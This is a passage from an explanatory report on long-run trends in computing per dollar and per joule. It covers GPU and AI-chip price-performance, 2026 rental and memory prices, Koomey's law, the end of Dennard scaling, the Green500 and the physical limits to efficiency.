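| 1975–1985 | 1.24× | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10× | 11 months |
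| 1995–2006 | 1.84× | 1.1 years |

Price-performance did not improve at a steady rate. Extrapolating the growth of 1975–1985 for another decade would have predicted a ninefold gain by 1995, but the actual gain, according to the same regression, was about 1,700-fold. Nordhaus couldn't determine exactly when the slow period began or what caused it.

### Slower progress on graphics chips

Several later estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reviewed four data series and found that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century. That is 1.78× a year, close to Nordhaus's rate for the end of the period he studied. Some agreement is expected, because two of the four series, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's own, used the same data from the roboticist Hans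 Moravec.

Recent growth was much slower. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that the price-performance of GPUs, which by then gave the most computing per dollar, was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15–26% a year. A separate series based on benchmark scores showed tenfold growth every 12 years.

It is less clear when the slowdown began. AI Impacts' rate was already low in data starting around 2011, but Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, conclude that the fall in computing costs slowed only from the mid-2010s. Their analysis includes new types of chips and cloud computing, which could explain the difference. Moving suitable work from an ordinary processor to a GPU around 2010 brought a large one-time gain, which a series containing only GPUs misses. AI Impacts acknowledged that its long-run and recent trends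 used somewhat different measures.

In 2022 Epoch AI published a larger study, which compared the 32-bit speeds of 470 GPUs with their prices. It merged two existing datasets to cover GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time (years) | 95% confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 | 1.33× |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 | 1.40× |
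| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 | 1.26× |
| All with 16-bit speeds | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 | 1.35× |

The faster growth for machine learning GPUs is weak evidence that those chips improved faster. The interval for their doubling time easily includes 2.46 years, and Epoch AI suspects that part of the growth came from researchers switching from middling GPUs to better ones. It recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years as the best estimate of hardware progress over the period.

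These rates are well above the one in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), which estimated that 32-bit arithmetic per dollar takes about 17 years to grow tenfold. Epoch AI's trend for all GPUs implies 8.2 years. Two differences in method each account for roughly a third of the gap between the two annual growth rates. AI Impacts followed only the GPUs with the best value at each date, and when Epoch AI did something similar, its estimate rose to 9.8 years. AI Impacts also used shop and reseller prices, and with manufacturers' launch prices its estimate fell to 12.5 years. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different GPUs and different years.

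AI Impacts found much faster progress in shorter number formats, with computing per dollar growing tenfold in about 10 years for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and in about 5 years for the 16-bit multiply-adds that tensor cores perform. Epoch AI distrusts the 5-year figure, which it says rests on only nine data points.

### The average AI chip sold, 2023 to 2025

Both groups gave every GPU model they included the same weight, regardless of how many were sold. Epoch AI's 2026 series instead weights 24 AI chips by spending. It covers the first quarter of 2023 through the last quarter of 2025, and its fitted growth rate is the 49% a year given earlier.

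Epoch AI publishes the spending on each main chip and its performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. Multiplying the two, adding up the products and dividing by total spending gives the average. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $0.76 billion on A100s (the generation before the H100), $1.83 billion on H100s and H200s, and $1.19 billion on everything else:

(0.63 × 0.76 + 0.80 × 1.83 + 1.28 × 1.19) ÷ 3.78 = 0.92

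The terms for the last quarter of 2025 are, in order, the H100 and H200, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, Amazon's Trainium2, Google's TPU v6e and everything else:

(1.00 × 0.61 + 1.76 × 15.51 + 2.33 × 32.03 + 4.38 × 1.34 + 5.88 × 1.63 + 2.42 × 9.00) ÷ 60.12 = 2.32

The unweighted average of those six values is 2.96. Only 5% of the money went to Trainium2 and TPU v6e, the two chips with the most computing per dollar.

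The same calculation for other quarters shows when the growth happened. Blackwell here means the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
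| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Almost all of the growth came from buyers switching chips, because performance per dollar hardly changes for any one chip. The GB200's rose from 1.72 to 1.76 in a year, entirely because of inflation, since Epoch AI gives it a single price throughout. The H100's rose more, from 0.80 to 1.00 over the whole period. Its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, which accounts for a 15% gain, and inflation accounts for another 8%.

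Some of the switching had little to do with better technology. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, has a performance per dollar of only 0.32. It made up 11% of spending in the first quarter of 2025 and none in the fourth. Without it, the first-quarter average would be 1.75 instead of 1.60, so its disappearance accounts for about a quarter of the growth between those two quarters.

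The growth rate also depends on how it is calculated. From the first quarter to the last, the average rose 2.5×, or 40% a year. Epoch AI's fitted line is steeper, at 49%, because the series was flat at the start, rose quickly and had nearly flattened again by the end. In the last quarter of 2025, the average grew only 2.5%. By then, buyers were spending most of their money on Blackwell chips. If every buyer of a GB200 in that quarter had bought GB300s instead, the average would have been 6% higher. Growth of 49% a year therefore can't continue without new generations of chips that buyers adopt about as quickly as before.

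New generations of GPUs have also become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that, after inflation, a GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as a P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37× in nine years. The price rose about 21% a year over that period. In Epoch AI's older GPU data, speed doubled every 2.31 years and speed per dollar every 2.46 years, which implies that the price of a typical GPU rose only 2% a year.

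### What the price includes

Some of the differences in measured price-performance come from who is paying and what the payment covers. The clearest case is Google's TPU v6e, which at the end of 2025 had 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. The GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit, while the TPU's is only Google's cost. If Google sold the v6e at a 60% gross margin, its performance per dollar would drop from 5.88 to about 2.35, about the same as the GB300's.

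Google's cost is the right price for estimating how much computing Google can afford, and Nvidia's sale price is right for a company that has to buy from Nvidia. Neither price measures technical progress alone. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, though Epoch AI hasn't yet included those sales. At the price those companies pay, the same TPU would provide less computing per dollar than at Google's cost. If Nvidia cut its margin, its chips would provide more computing per dollar without any technical improvement.

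Launch prices are easy to find, but they miss later discounts and shortages. In AI Impacts' data, the cost of GPU computing rose in 2017, which the group attributes to demand from cryptocurrency miners. The chips had not become slower and their launch prices had not changed, so a measure based on launch prices would have missed the rise. Epoch AI's prices for AI chips also miss later changes, except for the H100 and H200.

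A chip price also leaves out the rest of the computer. Nordhaus noted that an $809 Dell from late 2005 contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price covered things like the hard drive, software and assembly. He thought official statistics showed slower progress than his mainly because they included these other costs, and also because they tracked the prices of components instead of the cost of completing a task. The US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell 19% a year between 1969 and 2004 relative to other prices, while his measure of the cost of computing fell 51% a year over nearly the same period. But his own example suggests that the other parts explain little of that gap. Even if computation had gone from all of a computer's price to a quarter of it over 40 years, leaving out the other parts would change the annual price decline only from 45% to 48%.

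Servers and networking bring the hardware cost of an AI data center to roughly twice the cost of its chips, according to the formula that Pilz and colleagues used for AI supercomputers. If chips make up half of the total and their price halves, the total falls by a quarter. Performance per dollar then doubles for the chips but rises by only a third for the whole system. A rise in the price of other server parts also makes computing more expensive, even if chip prices stay the same.

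Renting avoids this problem because the rent covers the whole system, along with electricity, staff, idle time and the owner's profit. An H100 rented for $2.35 an hour, a typical contract price in March 2026, delivers at most:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds ÷ $2.35 = 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar

At that rental rate, a dollar buys less than a third of the 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP calculated by dividing four years of computing by the price of the chip alone. Four years of rent would come to $82,000, compared with $26,000 for the chip. Rents also respond to shortages within weeks, so they reflect what a new customer has to pay better than chip prices do, but they are a worse measure of how fast the hardware is improving.

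Rental prices also vary. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists H200s from $2.09 an hour at one provider to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure on the same day. The prices differ partly because the offers include different equipment. Advertised prices are often higher than what customers pay. In mid-October, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compared an index of actual transactions, at $2.74, with a sample of advertisements whose median was $3.53, 29% higher.

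### Rents and memory prices in 2026

The longest consistent series of H100 rental prices covers one-year contracts. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range containing the middle half of prices.

| Period | H100 rent per hour, one-year contract |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
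| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The middle of the rental price range fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025. A dollar therefore bought 1.8 times as much computing on the same chip, a gain of about 26% a year. By April 2026, the rent was back to its level of two years earlier.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges some rentals, puts the increase in H100 rental prices between October and March at almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35. A customer signing in March therefore got 28% less computing for the same money. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

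Advertised prices did not reflect this. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines its contract survey with prices it collects from cloud companies and marketplaces, was $2.84 in October and $2.80 in March. Providers of on-demand computing, which customers rent without a long commitment, tend to let their chips sell out rather than raise prices. By February on-demand H100s had sold out, so new customers could not rent them at the advertised price.

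SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to demand, especially from AI agents that carry out long tasks and from image and video generation. More expensive memory made the shortage worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for DDR5 and LPDDR5, which servers use alongside the high-bandwidth memory on AI chips, were heading for about five and four times their year-earlier levels, respectively. A fivefold DDR5 price adds 4% to a server's total cost for each 1% of the original cost that went on DDR5.

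Server makers then raised the prices of AI servers by much more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies responded by delaying or canceling purchases, because the higher prices reduced their expected returns. That kept new chips off the rental market while demand was growing, which pushed up rents for the chips already there.

Blackwell rental prices rose even faster. Tunguz, a venture investor, reported in April that the B200 had risen from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 on a price index run by the rental platform Ornn. Over those six weeks, its premium over the previous generation, the H200, widened from $0.28 to $1.80. Advertised prices were still catching up in the autumn. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon's price for reserving H100s rose 15% between August and October, to $5.97, and another provider, Runpod, raised its price 21%, to $3.99.

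财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news agency report of December 1, cites findings by The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. It attributes the fall to new US export controls, which left more chips for the American market, and to weaker demand from AI companies as borrowing became more expensive and data center construction ran into bottlenecks.

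Other figures in the report point to a smaller fall. The B200's on-demand price on Ornn dropped 8.8% between November 8 and 24. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, signed three- to five-year contracts for B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average. SpaceX cut its rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12, but Elon Musk said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

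A surplus of chips is plausible. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suspect that some AI developers rented more than they needed.

### Did a dollar buy more computing in 2026?

For most of the year, a dollar bought less computing for customers who kept renting the same chip. The one-year H100 contracts show this up to April. For later months, the best comparison is one provider's prices for the same product. Lambda, a cloud company, listed H100s at $3.99 an hour in October 2026, up from $2.99 in 2025, so a dollar bought a quarter less computing.

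By November, on-demand rents for newer chips had risen enough to cancel the benefit of moving to them. In Sarı's index, the median on-demand price was $9.32 an hour for a B300 and $3.92 for an H100, a ratio of 2.4. The B300 is 2.3 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the two chips offered almost the same computing per dollar. Only customers who could use the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, or who needed its larger memory, got better value.

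Customers who reserved chips in advance did better from the switch. The median reserved price was $5.02 for a B300 and $3.26 for an H100, so the B300 gave about 1.5 times as much 8-bit computing per dollar. Even that may not have made up for the general rise in rents. To match an H100 at October 2025's contract price of $1.70, a B300 would have to rent for:

$1.70 × 2.27 = $3.86 per hour

The reserved price at the start of November was 30% above this, so a dollar bought about 23% less computing than it had a year earlier. The actual drop could be smaller, because $5.02 is an advertised price and $1.70 is a negotiated one. It could be larger, because some customers were already renting Blackwell chips in 2025 and may have been getting more computing per dollar than an H100 provided at $1.70.

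Whether a dollar will buy more 8-bit computing at the end of the year than it did in October 2025 depends on how far the November price cuts spread. A 20% fall, like the one Cheah reported, would bring the B300 from $5.02 to $4.02, which is still slightly too high. A fall of 30–40% would bring it to $3.01–3.51, which would be low enough.

There is less evidence on purchases because Epoch AI doesn't yet have complete sales estimates for 2026. Finishing the move from the GB200 to the GB300 would add only about 6% to the average chip's performance per dollar, and a price increase of more than 6% for complete systems would cancel that gain. Given what SemiAnalysis reports about server prices, buyers of Blackwell systems early in the year probably got less computing per dollar than buyers in late 2025. Computing per dollar could still have improved over 2026 as a whole if Nvidia's next generation,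 Rubin, or cheaper chips from other designers sold in large numbers.

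## Computing per joule

Computations per joule grew about 1.56× a year from the 1940s to 2000 and about 1.3× a year after that. Leading AI chips have improved slightly faster, at about 1.4× a year, while the most efficient supercomputers have barely improved since 2024. Price increases and shortages made computing per dollar worse in 2026, but they don't change how many operations a chip performs per joule.

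### Koomey's trend

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, started from the price and speed data that Nordhaus had compiled and added electricity use. He and three colleagues published the results in 2011. Koomey (2010), in *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, defines the measure as:

computations per kilowatt-hour = computations per hour at full load ÷ kilowatt-hours used per hour at full load

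The speeds came from Nordhaus or from benchmarks that Koomey linked to Nordhaus's series. The electricity figures were measurements, not manufacturers' ratings. For early machines, Koomey used published surveys from 1955, 1961 and 1964. For many later ones, he measured old computers that still worked, including some in Microsoft's archive, a collector's house and his in-laws' basement. The computers ran at full load, and he subtracted the screen's power for portable ones.

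| Computers | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1946–2009 | 1.57 | 1.56× |
| Vacuum tube machines | 1.35 | 1.67× |
| Personal computers, 1975–2009 | 1.5 | 1.59× |
| After 2000 (later analysis) | 2.6 | 1.31× |

The trend line for all computers fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.983, but such a fit can hide a recent slowdown. Over 63 years, a doubling time of 1.57 years compounds to a factor of about a trillion. In the nine years after 2000, growth at the slower rate would have left efficiency only about five times lower than growth at the faster rate, a difference that hardly shows on a graph spanning a factor of a trillion.

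Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he found the doubling time of 2.6 years when he examined the years after 2000 separately, which he hadn't done before. Data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008–2016 lay almost exactly on the same trend. The AMD data are a useful check because they extend past 2009, but they cover only one company's products, and Koomey's coauthor on that work, Sam Naffziger, was an AMD employee. The slowdown makes a large difference to forecasts, since over ten years efficiency grows 83-fold with a doubling time of 1.57 years but only 14-fold with one of 2.6 years.

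### Dennard scaling and its end

Smaller transistors explain much of the improvement before 2000. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. The power it uses for switching is:

power = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor stores per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of times the transistor switches on and off per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of dividing the voltage and every dimension of the transistor by the same factor, k.

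The gate's area shrinks by a factor of k², and the insulating layer under it becomes thinner by a factor of k. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by thickness, so it falls by k. The voltage also falls by k, so the charge the transistor has to move (C × V) falls by k². The current falls only by k, so the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power is proportional to C × V² × switching frequency, so it changes by a factor of (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per unit of area stays the same.

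The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if the voltage and clock speed stay fixed.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 |
| Switches per second | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1/k |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 1/k |

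A typical chip generation made transistors about 1.4 times smaller in each direction. Under Dennard scaling, that cut the energy per switch by a factor of 2.7. With a new generation every two years, efficiency would grow 1.66× a year, slightly faster than Koomey's long-run trend. If the voltage stayed fixed, efficiency would grow only 1.18× a year.

Leakage stopped the voltage from falling. A transistor below its threshold voltage still lets a little current through, even when idle, and this leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, it rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops at best, and typically for every 80 or so. This figure depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it. At 80 millivolts per factor of ten, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts increases leakage about 300-fold.

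Designers couldn't lower the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Electrons also began to tunnel through the insulating layer once it was only a few atoms thick.

Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1.2 in the mid-2000s, which cut V² by a factor of 17. They have since fallen to roughly 0.75 volts, which cut V² by less than another factor of 3. When voltage barely falls, each new generation of chips produces more heat per unit of area even at the same clock speed, so chipmakers largely stopped raising clock speeds.

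Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000, while Strohmaier places it between 2005 and 2007. They may mostly be defining the end differently, since voltages fell more slowly for several years before they nearly stopped falling. Efficiency after 2000 still grew faster than the 1.18× a year that shrinking transistors alone would give, so small voltage cuts and better chip designs must have contributed too.

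### Peak load and typical use

Koomey's trend describes computers running at full load, but most computers rarely do. In *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (Electronic Design, 2016), Koomey and Naffziger estimate that these computers typically run at full load 1–2% of the time, and argue that the electricity they use in idle and standby modes matters more.

Suppose a laptop draws 30 watts at full load for 2% of the time and 5 watts when idle for the rest, an average of 5.5 watts. Halving the power at full load saves 5% of its electricity, while halving the idle power saves 45%.

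Efficiency in typical use improved much faster than peak efficiency. According to "Efficiency's brief reprieve" (Koomey, 2015), AMD's data and plans for 2008–2020 implied that efficiency doubled about every 1.5 years in typical use, compared with every 2.7 years at peak. The later years were projections, but a 2016 article found that the faster improvement had continued up to then.

This faster growth can't last, because idle power can't fall below zero. Over 12 years at these rates, efficiency in typical use would grow by a factor of about 256 and peak efficiency by a factor of about 22, so savings outside full load would have to contribute the remaining factor of about 12. In the laptop example, eliminating idle power entirely would contribute only a factor of 9. Once idle power is nearly gone, efficiency in typical use can grow only as fast as peak efficiency.

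Peak efficiency is the better measure for AI data centers, because their chips cost too much to leave idle for long and training keeps them busy for months.

### From the chip to the whole site

A chip's efficiency overstates the efficiency of the site around it. Epoch AI estimates that at peak operation, GPUs account for about 40% of the power an AI data center uses. The estimate multiplies three ratios, based mainly on Nvidia's GB200 systems:

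server power ÷ GPU power = 1.53

IT power ÷ server power = 1.14

total power ÷ IT power = 1.4

1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

For each watt that goes to the GPUs, another 0.53 goes to the rest of the server, 0.21 to network switches and other computing equipment, and 0.70 to cooling, lighting and conversion losses.

Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a higher share, 50–60% of the energy used in hyperscale data centers (the very large sites that cloud companies run). Better cooling could explain much of the difference. If a site's total power is only 1.1 times its IT power, Epoch AI's other two ratios give a GPU share of 52%. Epoch AI's 1.4 is also for a site at maximum load, when cooling may need more power than its yearly average.

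LineShine shows a similar gap between chip and machine efficiency. Cozma's figures for its processor, 60.3 teraflop/s at 690 watts, give 87 gigaflop per joule, but the machine achieves 52, or 60% of that. The processors' rated power adds up to 74% of the machine's power draw, and the processors reach 80% of their peak speed on HPL. Multiplying these two percentages also gives about 60%, so they account for the whole gap.

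More efficient buildings can't sustain a long trend in computing per joule. Eliminating all cooling and conversion losses from Epoch AI's typical site would give a one-time efficiency improvement of 1.4 times, equivalent to one year of progress in AI chips. By Pilz and colleagues' estimates, reductions in these losses improved efficiency by less than 2% a year between 2019 and 2025.

### The Green500 since 2007

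The table shows some of the systems that have led the Green500.

| List | Most efficient system | Gigaflop per joule | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Blue Gene/P (UK) | 0.36 | |
| June 2012 | Blue Gene/Q (US) | 2.1 | 1.47× |
| June 2017 | TSUBAME3.0 (Japan) | 14.1 | 1.46× |
| June 2022 | Frontier test system (US) | 62.7 | 1.35× |
| November 2024 | JEDI (Germany) | 72.7 | 1.06× |
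| November 2026 | KAIROS (France) | 73.3 | 1.00× |

The leading system's efficiency grew about 43% a year until 2022 and has grown less than 4% a year since. The ten most efficient systems didn't change between June and November 2026, according to Günsch's *Green500*.

All ten use Nvidia chips of the H100's generation or AMD's similarly old MI300A. Newer AI chips don't help because they are slow in 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 peaks at 96 gigaflop per joule in that format, and a B300 at only about 1. The stall on the Green500 is therefore real for scientific computing, but it doesn't show that AI chips have stopped improving.

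Small differences between Green500 scores mean little, because several systems score higher than their listed speed divided by their listed power. In TOP500's June table, KAIROS scores 73 gigaflop per joule, but dividing its speed by its power gives 66. Capella, a German system in sixth place, scores 68, but the same calculation gives 54. The likely reason is that owners can report a separate run tuned for efficiency. Tom's Hardware puts Fugaku, a Japanese machine that once held the speed record, at 14.8 gigaflop per joule without such tuning and 16.8 with it.

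Another Green500 system, Helios GPU in Poland, roughly tripled its number of cores between the two 2026 lists. Efficiency usually falls slightly as a machine grows, but Helios's score stayed at 66.95, so its owner probably kept the old measurement.

Machines that use only ordinary processors have continued to become more efficient. LineShine is 3.1 to 3.5 times as efficient as Fugaku, which took the speed record six years earlier and also has no accelerators. Efficiency therefore grew 21–23% a year between the two machines. LineShine still performs 29% less computation per joule than KAIROS.

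### AI chips

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, improves by 40% a year, and it still uses that figure. The AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied improved at a similar rate, 34% a year.

Meta's MTIA was the most efficient chip in the 2024 data, though not the fastest. It performed up to 2,100 gigaflop per joule, 50% more than the H100. MTIA is a small chip that uses little power, which can help efficiency because a chip that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage. By the switching formula, cutting the voltage by 10% cuts the energy per switch by 19%. A designer can thus improve efficiency by accepting less speed per chip, but the buyer then needs more chips for the same job.

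For newer chips, the growth rate depends mostly on the number format. Nvidia rates the B300 at about 1,100 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

| Format | H100 (gigaflop per joule) | B300 (gigaflop per joule) | Growth per year, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit on both | 2,800 | 4,100 | 1.13× |
| Shortest format on each | 2,800 (FP8) | 12,700 (FP4) | 1.65× |

The 40% trend lies between the two. Comparing two chips gives weaker evidence than a trend line through many, but it suggests that a company still training in 8 bits has gained less than 40% a year in computing per joule since the H100.

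Estimates for whole sites suggest a larger gain. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW of IT power for 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 630 watts per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 needs about 1,420 watts, including its share of the server and network, according to the formula that Pilz and colleagues used. The newer site gets about 2.25 times as much 8-bit computing from each watt as an H100 does, compared with 1.45 times for the B300 chip alone. Lower overheads in newer servers could account for a factor of about 1.2 of the difference, and the rest is within Epoch AI's margin of error for a site's power. Over three years, a factor of 2.25 would mean growth of 31% a year.

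### How far efficiency can still rise

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the circuit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is now Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, so the circuit must give off heat of at least kT ln 2 at temperature T. This is Landauer's limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin:

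1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

KAIROS uses 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules for each 64-bit operation, 4.8 billion times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. But a conventional circuit erases many bits in each operation, so the room for improvement is smaller. If each operation had to erase 1,000 bits, energy use could fall by a factor of at most about 5 million.

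Wikipedia's *Koomey's law* calculates that supercomputers will reach Landauer's limit around 2080 if efficiency keeps doubling every 2.6 years from its 2022 level. That date also implies that each operation erases about 1,000 bits, but a tenfold error in that number would move the date by less than nine years. The assumption of steady doubling is much more doubtful, given the Green500 results since 2022.

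Koomey used a different theoretical limit, from the physicist Richard Feynman, which would allow efficiency to improve by a factor of 10¹¹ from its 1985 level. By 2009 it had improved by a factor of less than 10⁵, so a factor of more than a million remained. If efficiency has doubled every 2.6 years since then, a factor of about 10,000 remains.

Transistors will probably reach a practical limit much sooner. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that today's transistor technology, CMOS, could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Their calculation adds up the energy needed for switching, for charging the wires between transistors and for leakage. The B300 performs 1.3 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, about 1/370 of that limit. Efficiency would reach the limit in the early 2040s if it grew by 40% a year, and in the late 2040s if it grew by 30% a year. The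 estimate is very uncertain, but a tenfold error would change the earlier date by only about seven years.

Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information by keeping enough of it to run each step backward, but no commercial AI chip works this way.

### Why electricity use keeps rising

Total electricity use falls only if computing grows more slowly than efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year. Efficiency grows 1.4× a year, so the power needed to run each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8× a year. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads.

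Training the largest models follows the same pattern. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a US electricity research institute, reports that the computation used for frontier training runs has grown 4.2× a year since 2018. Efficiency has grown 1.4× a year, so the energy per run has grown about 3× a year. Power demand has grown more slowly, at 2.2× a year, because developers have spread the work over longer runs, which reduces the number of chips needed at one time but not the total energy.

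OpenAI trained GPT-4, the record-breaking model of March 2023, on a cluster drawing 22 MW. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 with about 20 times as much computation at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. Power increased only about sevenfold because of more efficient hardware and other changes, such as a longer run.

A rebound effect occurs when better efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. For AI, the direct effect through electricity costs is probably small. Counting the overheads Epoch AI uses, an H100 draws 1.7 kilowatts, which costs $0.17 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 7% of the $2.35 rental price in March 2026. Halving the electricity needed would lower the cost of computing by about 4%, which can't explain growth of 2.5× a year. Ostrovsky attributes the growth mainly to larger models, whose better abilities attract more customers. ChatGPT's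 weekly users rose from 50 million in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026.

Efficiency has a stronger effect where a site can't get more power. An operator with a 100 MW connection who installs chips that are twice as efficient will usually run twice as much computing rather than use half the power. Buyers of personal computers did something similar. Between 1976 and 2009, the performance of a computer doubled every 1.5 years, as fast as its efficiency, so the typical machine used about as much power at full load in 2009 as in 1976. Total electricity use rose because people bought more computers.

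EPRI forecasts that the largest training runs will each draw more than 4 GW by 2030, up from 100–150 MW in 2025, even after accounting for further hardware efficiency gains of 33–52% a year.

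## Why the three trends slowed at different times

Energy efficiency began improving more slowly around 2000, as soon as chip voltages nearly stopped falling. The supercomputer speed record didn't slow until around 2013, because laboratories kept building machines that used more power and cost more. Growth in computing per dollar has sped up and slowed several times. It also depends on what sellers charge, so it changes with product launches and profit margins as well as with technology.

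### Dates and causes

| Series | Date of change | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, ordinary computers | About 2000 | 1.56× | 1.31× | Chip voltages nearly stopped falling |
| Slowest TOP500 machine | June 2008 | 1.91× | 1.55× | Buyers added processors more slowly |
| Fastest TOP500 machine | About 2013 | 1.94× | 1.36× | Power use nearly stopped growing |
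| Computing per dollar, personal computers and then GPUs | Mid-2000s to mid-2010s | 1.84× | 1.33× | Unclear |
| Computing per dollar, average AI chip sold | Mid-2024 | 1.06× | About 2× | Buyers switched to Blackwell |

The first and fourth rows are less exact than the others. The 1.56× comes from a line fitted through 2009, so it includes some of the slower years. The fourth row compares two kinds of hardware, which may account for part of the change.

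Computing per dollar grew 1.84× a year between 1995 and 2006, even though energy efficiency improved more slowly in the middle of that period. Buyers could accept a computer that used more power as long as it was cheap and fast, so a slowdown in efficiency doesn't have to slow the growth of computing per dollar at the same time.

### How the record kept its pace after 2000

A machine's speed is its efficiency multiplied by its power. The record grew about 1.9× a year both before and after 2000. If supercomputers became more efficient at the same rate as ordinary computers, their power use had to grow faster once efficiency slowed:

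before 2000: 1.9 ÷ 1.56 = 1.22× a year

after 2000: 1.9 ÷ 1.31 = 1.45× a year

The available power data support the second figure. The record holder's power use grew 1.50× a year between Roadrunner in 2008 and Tianhe-2 in 2013. Feldman found that the highest power use of any listed machine rose from about 2 MW in 2007 to 17.8 MW in 2017. Tianhe-2 had already reached 17.8 MW in 2013, so the maximum grew about 1.44× a year for six years and did not grow in the next four.

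Growth like that soon runs into a limit. HPCwire's *Powering Up Exascale* (2011) put the cost of electricity at about $1 million per megawatt per year, and reported that the US Department of Energy shared DARPA's 20 MW limit for an exaflop/s machine. If power use grows by a factor s each year, the time it takes to reach a ceiling is:

years = ln(ceiling ÷ current power) ÷ ln s

Roadrunner drew 2.3 MW in mid-2008. If the power use of record machines had grown 1.45× a year from then, it would have reached 20 MW after 5.8 years, in early 2014. That is close to when the slowdown actually happened, but the agreement is partly luck, since the 20 MW ceiling was American and Tianhe-2 was Chinese. Even doubling the ceiling to 40 MW would delay the slowdown by less than two years.

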